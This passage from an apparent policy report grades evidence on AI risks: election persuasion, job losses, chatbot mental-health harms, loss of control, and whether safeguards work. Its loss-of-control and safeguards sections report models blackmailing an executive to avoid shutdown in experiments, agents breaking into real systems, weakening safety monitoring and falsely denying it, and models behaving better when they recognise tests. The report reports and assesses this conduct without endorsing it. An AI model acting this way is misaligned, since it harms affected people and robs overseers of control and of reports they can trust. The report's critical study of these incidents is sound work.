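The covert result also applies only to basic income, a subject that people rarely discuss. Before an election, many more users might ask a chatbot about the candidates, which would give a biased chatbot plenty of chances to argue. But Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few people have firm views on it, and opinions about candidates are probably harder to change.

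The UN panel published its account of elections before the results on covert persuasion appeared. The account cites laboratory research in which a model optimised for persuasion moved opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points, a figure with the same limits as the 21. It also describes real cases from outside the laboratory. Researchers found 82 deepfakes impersonating public figures in 38 countries in the year to July 2024. About half the world's population lived in countries with national elections in 2024. In one case, automated phone calls used a clone of a head of state's voice to urge people not to vote in a primary.

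The panel also includes the presidential election that Romania's Constitutional Court annulled. Part of the dispute was whether a platform had shown users far more content supporting one candidate than a rival, which the platform denies. That question concerns how an algorithm distributes content, so the case provides little evidence about whether chatbots or deepfakes change votes.

The panel is inconsistent about how strong this evidence is. In one chapter it writes that there are documented cases of elections "being heavily influenced" by deepfakes, but in its box on elections it writes that some experts see AI interference in recent examples and others contest this. The second statement is better supported, because the panel does not estimate how many votes changed in any of the cases. Bengio and colleagues also found little sign of a large effect outside the laboratory. Only about 1%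 of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-generated, though that count would miss unrecognised AI text.

| Claim | Grade, December 2026 | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| An open conversation with a persuasive AI can change people's opinions, at least for a while | Shown in the laboratory; high confidence | Trials with voters who are not paid to take part |
| A chatbot that argues covertly changes its users' opinions only slightly | Shown in a field trial; medium confidence | A trial on a subject that users often raise, such as an election |
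| People use AI to try to influence elections | Documented, not measured; high confidence | A systematic count of attempts |
| AI has changed the result of an election | Argued from theory; low confidence | Evidence of how many votes changed in a close contest |

A small effect could still matter in a close election. If a third of voters used a biased chatbot, and it moved 1% of those users from one candidate to the other, the gap between the candidates would change by about 0.7 percentage points, which is more than the winning margin in some elections. A regulator could check for this kind of bias by asking the same chatbot about both candidates many times and comparing the answers, without proving that anyone changed their vote.

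## Which claims about jobs, chatbot users and loss of control are well supported?

AI can also do harm when nobody sets out to misuse it. An employer may use it to replace staff, a chatbot may encourage a troubled user's delusions, and an agent may ignore its instructions. All three have happened, but people often cite these cases as proof of something larger, such as mass unemployment or machines that nobody can stop.

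### Jobs

A popular claim is that AI is already putting large numbers of people out of work. The American senator Josh Hawley, who wants companies to report AI-related layoffs to the government, has said that AI is "already replacing American workers". He has also said that experts expect it could drive unemployment up to 10–20% within five years (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). These figures match a 2025 forecast by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, so Hawley's claim about experts may rest on the forecast of one person, whose company sells AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) cites Amodei's forecast as one end of a very wide range.

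The most quoted count comes from the bank Goldman Sachs. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that between May 2023 and October 2026, companies announced 208,000 layoffs that they attributed to AI. This is good evidence of what companies said, but it leaves out hiring freezes and workers who left without being replaced, and it includes layoffs that might have happened anyway. The count averages about 5,000 a month, whereas Goldman used its own model in June to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries that AI affects.

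The monthly figures for job cuts attributed to AI are hard to explain as a record of automation. According to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, employers cited AI for a record 38,579 job cuts in May and 1,265 in October. That is a 97% drop, and AI did not become less useful in those months. A few very large announcements could produce such a swing, and so could a change in what companies wanted investors to hear. The number rose again in November, when insurers and makers of consumer products, as well as technology companies, were citing AI.

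Companies that cut jobs "because of AI" can also mean several things. When Block, a payments company, cut 4,000 workers in February, its co-founder Jack Dorsey said that a smaller team could do more with the tools it was building. The software company Atlassian said that cutting 1,600 roles would help pay for investment in AI, but nobody claimed that AI would do those people's work. The Irish Times (2026), in an article from the Financial Times, gives both examples and quotes the Oxford economist Carl-Benedikt Frey, who thinks many companies announce such cuts to "impress" investors. But fewer than half of the announcements in the past year lifted the company's share price the next day.

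An employer's stated reason for layoffs seems to depend on who is asking, which makes it weak evidence of the real reason. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers filing notice of a mass layoff to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to it. In the first year or so, more than 160 companies filed notices and none blamed AI or automation, according to the National Law Review. Yet employers across the United States publicly attributed 54,694 job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2025. Some companies may have exaggerated to investors, and others may have kept quiet on the form. A company cutting staff to pay for AI could also have honestly left the box blank.

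#### The American payroll study

Payroll records are better evidence than announcements. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at American firms that use the payroll company ADP. It sorts occupations into five groups by how susceptible the work is to automation by language models. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 young workers instead of 110 for every 100 in November 2022). In July 2025 the gap was 15%.

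The 19% is a gap between two groups, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9%, because the less exposed occupations grew. Employment across the whole sample rose by about 6%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy.

They also found that the gap came from employers hiring fewer young people. Young workers had become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and the drop was at least as large where exposure to AI was highest as where it was lowest. Counting layoffs would therefore miss the clearest sign of trouble in the American data.

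It is less certain that AI caused the gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, not causal. Exposed jobs tend to require a degree. When the researchers adjusted for this, the difference between the most and least exposed groups fell from 18 percentage points to 9. One explanation is that something else has gone wrong for graduates, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic. Another is that AI is particularly good at what people learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

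The timing also weakens the case that AI caused the decline. The most exposed occupations grew rapidly early in the pandemic and were already declining relative to others before ChatGPT was released. About 13 points of the 30-point relative fall since mid-2020 only reversed that growth. The firms in the ADP data are also not typical. In a national survey covering 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 2.2%, compared with 13.2% in the ADP data for a similar period. The survey's margin of error included zero.

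Critics have offered other explanations, and much of the dispute has been about interest rates, which began rising months before ChatGPT appeared. Iscenko and Millet (2026), one of whom is Google's chief economist, argue that the AI diagnosis is flawed. In a reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accepted that interest rates affect employment overall but doubted that they explain a fall concentrated among beginners. The later data support them on this point. The 18-point difference remains unchanged after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and the gap kept widening after rates began to fall.

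#### The Danish study

Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers who use chatbots with similar workers who do not. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants and teachers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the effect of chatbot use on pay and hours was close to zero, and they could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. Even workers who said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day earned no more as a result.

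The two studies agree more than people who cite them as opposites suggest. Humlum and Vestergaard found that early-career employment had also fallen in Denmark in several of the same exposed occupations, but it had not fallen more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots. Young workers' share of employment dropped by about 0.6 percentage points. At the most pessimistic end of the margin of error, those workplaces could account for 0.14 points of that drop, which is less than a quarter.

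| | American study | Danish study |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Young workers in more and less exposed occupations | Workers and workplaces that use chatbots, and similar ones that don't |
| Data up to | June 2026 | December 2024 |
| Main result | A 19% gap in employment at ages 22 to 25 | No effect on pay or hours above 2% |
| Main weakness | Something else may have hit the same occupations | Can miss effects on employers that have not adopted chatbots |

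Both results could be right if employers are hiring fewer beginners because they expect AI to do the work soon, whether or not they use it yet. The American comparison would detect that drop in hiring, but the Danish one would not, because firms with and without chatbots would cut back by similar amounts. Both could also be right if AI has little to do with the fall in either country, or if most of the effect came after 2024, as AI improved, since the Danish data do not cover the agents of 2026.

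The UN panel instead attributed the contrast to differences between countries' institutions. That looks doubtful, because Humlum and Vestergaard say hiring and firing cost about as little in Denmark as in the United States, and young workers lost ground in both countries.

Some evidence suggests that AI creates jobs. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, cites a finding that employment at firms grew by 10% in the two years after they adopted AI products for businesses. But growing firms can more easily afford new software, so the growth may have started before they adopted AI.

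| Claim | Grade, December 2026 | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| AI has replaced some workers | Documented, not measured; medium confidence | Company records showing which tasks AI took over |
| AI has reduced the hiring of young people in exposed occupations | Documented, not measured; low confidence | Danish-style data for 2025 and 2026, including firms' reasons for not hiring |
| AI has caused large job losses across the economy | Argued from theory; low confidence, and current data count against it | A rise in unemployment concentrated in exposed occupations |

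The second claim gets a low grade because the fall in hiring is well documented but AI's part in it is not. The third could change quickly in a recession. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Goldman's economists found companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns. First-time claims for unemployment benefit in the United States fell in July to their lowest weekly level since 1969, so nobody has yet seen how employers with access to current AI would respond to a recession.

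Governments are trying to get better data. From July 2027, California will require employers to tell workers when AI is responsible for a mass layoff, and the state will publish a quarterly summary. Unless California defines "responsible" more clearly than New York's form does, the summary may show little more than which companies chose to mention AI. Questions about hiring would be more useful, because the American study found the change in hiring.

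### Chatbots, mental health and loneliness

The usual claims are that chatbots drive people to suicide, cause "AI psychosis" and make young people lonely. These claims rest on individual cases, surveys that find correlations, and a few experiments.

In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility. Lawsuits can provide evidence that most research lacks, because lawyers can obtain whole conversations that a developer would not otherwise release. But the families who sue are not a random sample, and many cases never reach a verdict. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, agreed to settle several such suits, so no court decided what the chatbots had caused.

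Doctors have also published reports on individual patients. In *“You’re Not Crazy”*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. In the chat logs, the chatbot encouraged the belief and told her she wasn't crazy. She had also been taking prescription stimulants and going without sleep, either of which can contribute to psychosis. The report is strong evidence that a chatbot reinforced a delusion, but it can't establish whether she would have become ill without one.

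More such cases would not show whether chatbots raise the overall number of suicides. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that over a billion people use conversational AI every week. The World Health Organization's estimates imply about nine suicides a year per 100,000 people worldwide. At that rate, about 90,000 chatbot users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. Many would probably have talked to a chatbot in their last weeks, especially since one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness.

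Developers can't treat the same arithmetic as evidence that chatbots are safe. If chatbots raised the risk by 2%, there would be about 1,800 extra deaths a year, an increase too small to detect in national statistics. Chatbots may also prevent some deaths by persuading people to seek help, but those cases don't lead to lawsuits.

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI reported at the time, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. These figures show how many people in distress a chatbot's answers can reach. They don't show how many people ChatGPT has made ill, because users may have been ill before they started using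 it.

#### Does an AI friend make people lonely?

In November 2026, Gallup reported on a survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, according to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Talking to AI instead of friends may have made some people lonely, while others may have turned to AI because they were already lonely. The survey measured loneliness and AI use at the same time, so it can't show which came first. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so AI had not generally replaced friends.

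An experiment can provide the causal evidence that the survey lacks, but only about what the researchers assign at random. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different types of conversation. The people who used it most were lonelier at the end and socialised less. But participants chose how long to talk, so this result is only a correlation. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

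The claim that chatbots have reinforced delusions or suicidal thoughts in some vulnerable users is "documented, not measured, medium confidence". The rating would rise to high confidence if courts or independent doctors examined complete conversations in more cases and reached the same conclusion. The claims that chatbots have raised the rates of suicide or psychosis, and that AI friendship makes young people lonelier, are both "argued from theory, low confidence", because each has a plausible mechanism but nobody has shown the effect.

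Three feasible studies would provide better evidence. Psychiatric clinics could ask every new patient about chatbot use, as they ask about alcohol, and compare the answers with those of similar people who are well. Researchers could pay some volunteers to give up companion apps for two months. Developers could run the most informative study. When they make a chatbot less flattering, they could give the new version to a random half of users first and let outside researchers compare the two halves.

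### Loss of control

Some people claim that AI will blackmail people to save itself, or that it has already escaped human control.

The blackmail story comes from an experiment. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, gave 16 leading models access to the email of an invented company. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and was going to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%.

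Those percentages come from one artificial situation, which the researchers had adjusted until blackmail was almost the only way for the model to avoid being replaced. They do not show that a model in an ordinary office would blackmail someone 96% of the time, or at all. Lynch and colleagues knew of no case of a model doing this in real use. But nobody had told the models to blackmail anyone, and models from several developers did it, so the behaviour is not a quirk of one company's training.

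One objection is that the models recognised the plot as far-fetched and played along. Lynch and colleagues tested this by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. This counts against the objection, although what a model writes about its beliefs may not accurately reflect why it acts. The difference also shows why evaluation awareness matters.

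#### The incidents of 2026

When Bengio and colleagues judged in February that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, most of the evidence of agents defying people came from experiments. By the autumn there were real cases. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, one of its agents broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI also described agents that had weakened the company's safety monitoring, one of which falsely denied doing so.

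Anthropic (2026) disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. One model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. Britain's AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that during its own testing in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm.

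These incidents show that AI agents sometimes break their instructions and that this can affect people outside the laboratory. The evidence is unusually strong for a claim about AI. Two rival companies and a government institute have reported such behaviour, although the companies had commercial reasons not to, and some of the affected organisations have confirmed it. Many of the incidents began as tests, some with the usual safeguards turned off, but the portal and the police website were real.

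These incidents do not establish that control could be lost for good. The agents did things nobody had authorised, sometimes for weeks before anyone noticed, but people could still stop them. An agent that nobody could stop would have to keep itself running on computers its developer could not reach, pay for or steal the use of those computers, and survive a determined search. None of the disclosures described here shows an agent doing that.

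A worried reader would say that the February judgement rested on what AI could not yet do, and that such judgements go out of date fastest. The behaviour that researchers had to provoke in 2025 appeared during routine work in 2026. When the British institute replayed its incident and told the model that the target was a real and unrelated person, the model attacked just as often, so it had probably not mistaken the target for part of a game. If models are already willing, in some sense, to break rules, only their limited ability prevents something worse, and that ability is growing quickly. METR gave this view some support in October, when it agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, but mainly because their abilities were limited. Bengio also took the worried side in his speech to the UN Security Council.

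A sceptic would answer that the agents were pursuing tasks people had given them, too stubbornly and with bad judgement, and that this is a product fault rather than an attempt to escape human control. OpenAI thought the cases its monitoring found might be "benign" over-persistence, though it had no satisfying explanation for them. Nineteen cases may also be very few compared with the number of tasks agents complete, and developers found them partly because they were looking for them. Newer Claude models attacked less often when the British institute repeated the test. Training may be solving the problem, but the newer models also remarked more often that they were being tested, so they may have attacked less only because they recognised the test.

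As sceptics argue, the incidents are compatible with ordinary engineering faults, but worried readers are right that this matters less as agents become more capable. An agent that switches off its monitoring because it wrongly believes it has permission is just as hard to monitor as one that does so to escape control. The incidents cannot show whether developers will correct such faults faster than agents gain the ability to do lasting damage.

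| Claim | Grade, December 2026 | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents sometimes break instructions and affect real people and systems | Documented, not measured; high confidence | The number of incidents per million agent tasks would raise the grade |
| Some models will blackmail someone to avoid being shut down | Shown in the laboratory; medium confidence | The same behaviour in ordinary use, or its absence in more realistic tests |
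| People could permanently lose control of an AI system | Argued from theory; low confidence | An agent that kept running despite its operator's serious attempts to stop it |

The last claim, about permanent loss of control, gets the same grade as the claim that AI has caused large job losses, but for a different reason. Payroll records could have shown large job losses and did not. There is no comparable test for a permanent loss of control, because the only observation that could fully confirm it would come too late to be useful. Governments can still ask for evidence on the steps that would lead to it. They could require developers to report how long each unauthorised action lasted before anyone noticed, how long it then took to stop the agent, and whether the agent tried to avoid being stopped. If those times grew longer as models improved, that would give the theoretical argument some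 empirical support.

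## How strong is the evidence that safeguards and policies work?

A claim that a risk is under control needs the same scrutiny as a claim that the risk exists. Suppose a developer announces that its chatbot now has a filter for questions about dangerous viruses. The announcement is good evidence that the filter exists, but a minister who hears only the announcement can easily assume that the filter also works and reduces harm. Someone has to test the filter to know whether it works, and has to find out whether fewer people get dangerous help to know whether it reduces harm.

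Most of the public evidence shows only that measures exist. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These documents describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. Most such measures are voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of them into law. OpenAI (2026) published another framework in May to explain how its practices match the rules in California and the European Union. In a foreword to the Safety Report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw calls the world's risk management frameworks "still immature", with "limited quantitative benchmarks".

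A company can also change its own framework. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes since February that include new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety, that Anthropic has dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, since an old threshold may no longer make sense for new models, but a limit offers little protection if the company can move it on reaching it.

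The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found dozens of governance instruments in use that aim to build ethics and human rights into AI systems. It describes them as fragmented and says they "rarely measure real-world effectiveness". The instruments may still work, but a government that copies one from another country will usually struggle to find out whether it worked there.

### Safeguards in use

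In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes in full, Amodei writes that Anthropic has "seen and blocked potential attempts" to misuse its models for biological weapons. This is better evidence than a policy document because it concerns real users. But the number of blocked attempts does not show how many got through, and a rise in blocked attempts could mean a better filter or more attackers.

The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, so during those months it could have assured a minister in good faith that the safeguard was working. It raised its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon, though not above "low".

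Developers sometimes switch safeguards off on purpose. At a briefing reported in Gioino (2026), *'We can't trust them completely'*, Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said that companies had often not applied safeguards to the models they run internally. OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off in the test during which its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models were running without theirs when they broke into three companies. Testers have a good reason to do this, because a filter can hide what a model can do. But good results for the public product are therefore weak evidence about the same model inside the company.

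Bengio and colleagues also discuss layered defences, in which a developer combines several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. As an invented example, suppose each of three safeguards stops 90% of misuse attempts. If they fail independently, 1 attempt in 1,000 gets past all three. If they share a weakness that lets the same 5% of attempts past all three, about 50 in 1,000 get through, even though each safeguard still stops 90% in its own test. An official should therefore ask for the success rate of the whole system. In the Hugging Face case, the safeguards were off and OpenAI's monitoring also failed to flag what the agents were doing.

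### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms have long had to write them, and regulators check them for gaps in the reasoning. The method suits AI because no single test can show that a model is safe.

Anthropic's August report follows a similar pattern. Its section on misalignment, meaning that a model has goals or tendencies its developer did not intend, contains eight numbered claims. One is that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims:

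| Evidence | How likely it makes hidden misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour | Somewhat unlikely |
| The way Anthropic trained these particular models | Somewhat unlikely |
| Tests of the models' behaviour | Unlikely |

None of the four pieces of evidence is enough to support "very unlikely" on its own. Together they can be, but only if they don't share a flaw. If models can recognise tests, for example, both the new models' good results and the earlier models' good record become less reassuring. Anthropic lists this possibility among the section's limitations. It also had Claude review the assessment, but that is not much of an independent check.

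Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

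Anthropic could accurately quote the verdict, and a critic could accurately quote the complaint, but the reason behind the verdict matters most to a policymaker. Because the verdict relies on the model's limited capabilities, the review provides little evidence that Anthropic's safeguards would work against a model that could cause a catastrophe. Somebody also has to repeat the assessment for each more capable model, since limited capabilities stop being a reason for reassurance as models improve.

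### What the reviewers could and could not see

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

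METR's second assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI speeds up AI research, models may improve faster than anyone can develop safeguards for them. METR had much more access for this assessment, which it published in November. It again agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

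Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders cannot tell whether they would have read it as METR did. Readers could check far more of METR's pilot study of four developers earlier in the year, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), because the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where METR said so.

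The public and private versions of a report can leave different impressions even when neither is false. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a report whose public version said that Anthropic's research had sped up significantly, but by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. A reader of the public version would probably have assumed that the speed-up was further below 2.

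Outside review can also lead a company to find its own mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) for break-ins during tests and found three. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, the company came across a set that the search had missed. That set contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

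In March, METR (2026) judged the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 to be very low, partly because people had used the model for weeks without a major incident. The January break-in happened in a test, so it does not directly contradict that reasoning. But nobody noticed it for seven months, and a lack of known incidents is weak evidence of safety if nobody has searched for them properly. Anthropic has since scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

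*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), by a METR employee, argues that it is too early to talk of outsiders "verifying" safety claims. Companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise to prove or disprove, and it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on safety tests. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can also judge the investigators. Publication would also help ministers, who would otherwise have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

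### Commitments that nobody outside has checked

OpenAI set out its commitments in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), after a research model gained limited internet access and the company paused work on its most capable models. The document is good evidence of what OpenAI says it does. The table lists suggested ways to verify those claims.

| OpenAI's commitment | Evidence that it exists | Evidence that it works |
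|---|---|---|
| Frontier training runs have no live internet access | An outside inspection of the network | Outside testers look for a connection and find none |
| A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order | Records of past halts | Unannounced drills, timed from the moment an agent breaks a rule |
| Safety cases support important decisions | Reviewers can read them in full | Reviewers reach the same conclusion from the underlying evidence |
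| A review takes place before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release | Records of each review | Reviews sometimes delay or stop a model, for reasons that outsiders find sound |

The 35 seconds are counted from the halt order, so they exclude the time it takes to notice a problem. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI had promised in August to halt a flagged process if staff could not confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. An agent could therefore run for half an hour after an alert, and much longer if no alert came. Gioino reports that OpenAI's agents had passed notes to one another for months before the Hugging Face break-in.

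OpenAI also has its strongest models continually test the containment. This is useful, but it isn't independent, and a misaligned model might not report every weakness it found.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Companies also use AI to find software flaws before attackers do, and this safeguard is easier to measure because repairs can be counted. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. On those figures, about 4% had a recorded fix.

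The count supports the criticism that finding flaws doesn't by itself make software safer. It doesn't show that 96% of the reports were useless, since some may have been only days old, and maintainers may have repaired flaws that were still listed as open in the ledger. A better measure would be the typical time from report to repair, calculated separately for serious flaws.

Maintainers' resources probably make a large difference. Mozilla fixed hundreds of Firefox bugs in one month, but it employs engineers, while many smaller projects are maintained by volunteers. If repairs are the bottleneck, a government would gain more by paying maintainers than by paying for another tool that finds flaws.

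### What a good study would look like

Suppose a government wants banks to delay large payments to new recipients, so that victims of voice cloning have time to check who called them. Banks could apply the delay to a random half of their customers for a year, and researchers could compare how much each half lost to fraud. The researchers would publish their plan first, so they could not choose the most flattering result afterwards. They would also count the genuine payments that were delayed, because a policy can reduce fraud and still do more harm than good. However, criminals might switch to customers without the delay, which would make the policy look more effective than it was.

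Researchers could test safeguards on AI models in a similar way. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, one group of novices used AI with the filters for dangerous requests turned off. A third group, using AI with the filters on, could have shown whether the filters removed any advantage that AI gave. The comparison would have been of little use in that trial, because AI gave the novices no measurable advantage on the main tasks. The result might be different with the models of late 2026.

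Researchers can rarely assign rules at random when the rules apply to only a handful of leading developers, and nobody can count the catastrophes a rule has prevented. They can instead compare countries that adopt a rule at different times, or one developer's record before and after a rule takes effect. They would need an outcome they can measure often enough, such as how long developers take to stop an unauthorised action. The comparison would still be imperfect because the models would change in the meantime.

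Even a basic check of whether a policy works is better than none. In the early layoff forms filed in New York, no employer cited AI or automation as a cause, but anyone who had only counted the forms would have called that policy a success.

Good studies of AI policies seem to be rare. The UN panel put the effectiveness of existing rules and codes on its list of questions that it could not yet answer with confidence. The same scale used for risk claims gives these grades:

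| Claim | Grade, December 2026 | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers have written safety frameworks | Documented and measured; high confidence | Companies withdrawing them |
| Filters have stopped real attempts to make biological weapons | Documented, not measured; low confidence | Outside access to the blocked attempts, and an estimate of how many got through |
| Safety frameworks have reduced the harm from AI | Argued from theory; low confidence | A comparison of incident rates under stronger and weaker frameworks |
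| The risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low | Argued from theory; low confidence | A safety case that well-informed outsiders find adequate |

The low confidence in the last row reflects the weaknesses that METR found in the argument, not a high risk.

Legislators can make later studies of a policy much easier by deciding, before the policy begins, how to measure its effect. If a duty to report AI incidents starts in January, somebody needs to count incidents in the months before, using the same definition. Otherwise, when reports increase, nobody will know whether AI has become more dangerous or companies have started reporting what was already happening.

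## How should the evidence be presented to non-specialists?

Grading evidence carefully achieves little if the minister misunderstands the result. Shields and Eje (2026), in *Report Release*, examined the backgrounds of American state legislators and found that very few knew much about AI. They recommend placing the expertise elsewhere, including among legislative staff. Legislators would then depend heavily on how those staff write a briefing. Researchers have tested how people understand evidence, but mostly with material on climate, unemployment or aid programmes.

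### What readers take "likely" to mean

The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries what the IPCC's probability words meant. One sentence described more frequent heatwaves as "very likely", by which the IPCC means at least 90%. Most participants took it to mean about 70%, according to Fordham University. People also overestimated low probabilities. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that only 27% of the 10,000 participants read the terms as the IPCC intended, and 40% did when they also saw the numbers.

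Numbers help, but most people still misread probability terms such as "likely". Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to narrow the range where the data allow, for example by writing "likely (65–75%)" when the word alone could cover 60–85%. A briefing can give such a range each time it uses one of these terms, since few ministers will look for a key in an appendix.

The word "unlikely" causes particular trouble. Some people take it to mean a 5% chance and others 50%, according to Juanchich (2020). *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such negative terms with positive ones like "a small probability". "An AI-assisted attack on the grid is unlikely" may sound like a reason to stop reading, while "There is a small chance, about 5%, of an AI-assisted attack on the grid" keeps the reader's attention on the attack.

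These findings should carry over well to AI because they concern ordinary words. But they help only when someone can estimate a probability. When nobody can, briefers should say so and leave the number out.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Officials may leave out uncertainty because they fear it will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this fear in five experiments with 5,780 people. In one, participants read a figure for British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming, then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

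| How the text expressed uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| A range, such as "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000" | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| A statement that the figure could be "somewhat higher or lower" | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The vague sentence reduced trust, while the range had no statistically significant effect on it. The researchers then worked with BBC News, whose website showed some readers an unemployment rate of 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Those readers trusted the number and the statisticians about as much as readers who saw no range did.

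Adding the word "estimated" did not by itself make people think a figure was uncertain. In one experiment, giving the best estimate followed by a range did not noticeably lower trust in the number, but giving the range alone, or using a "±" sign, did.

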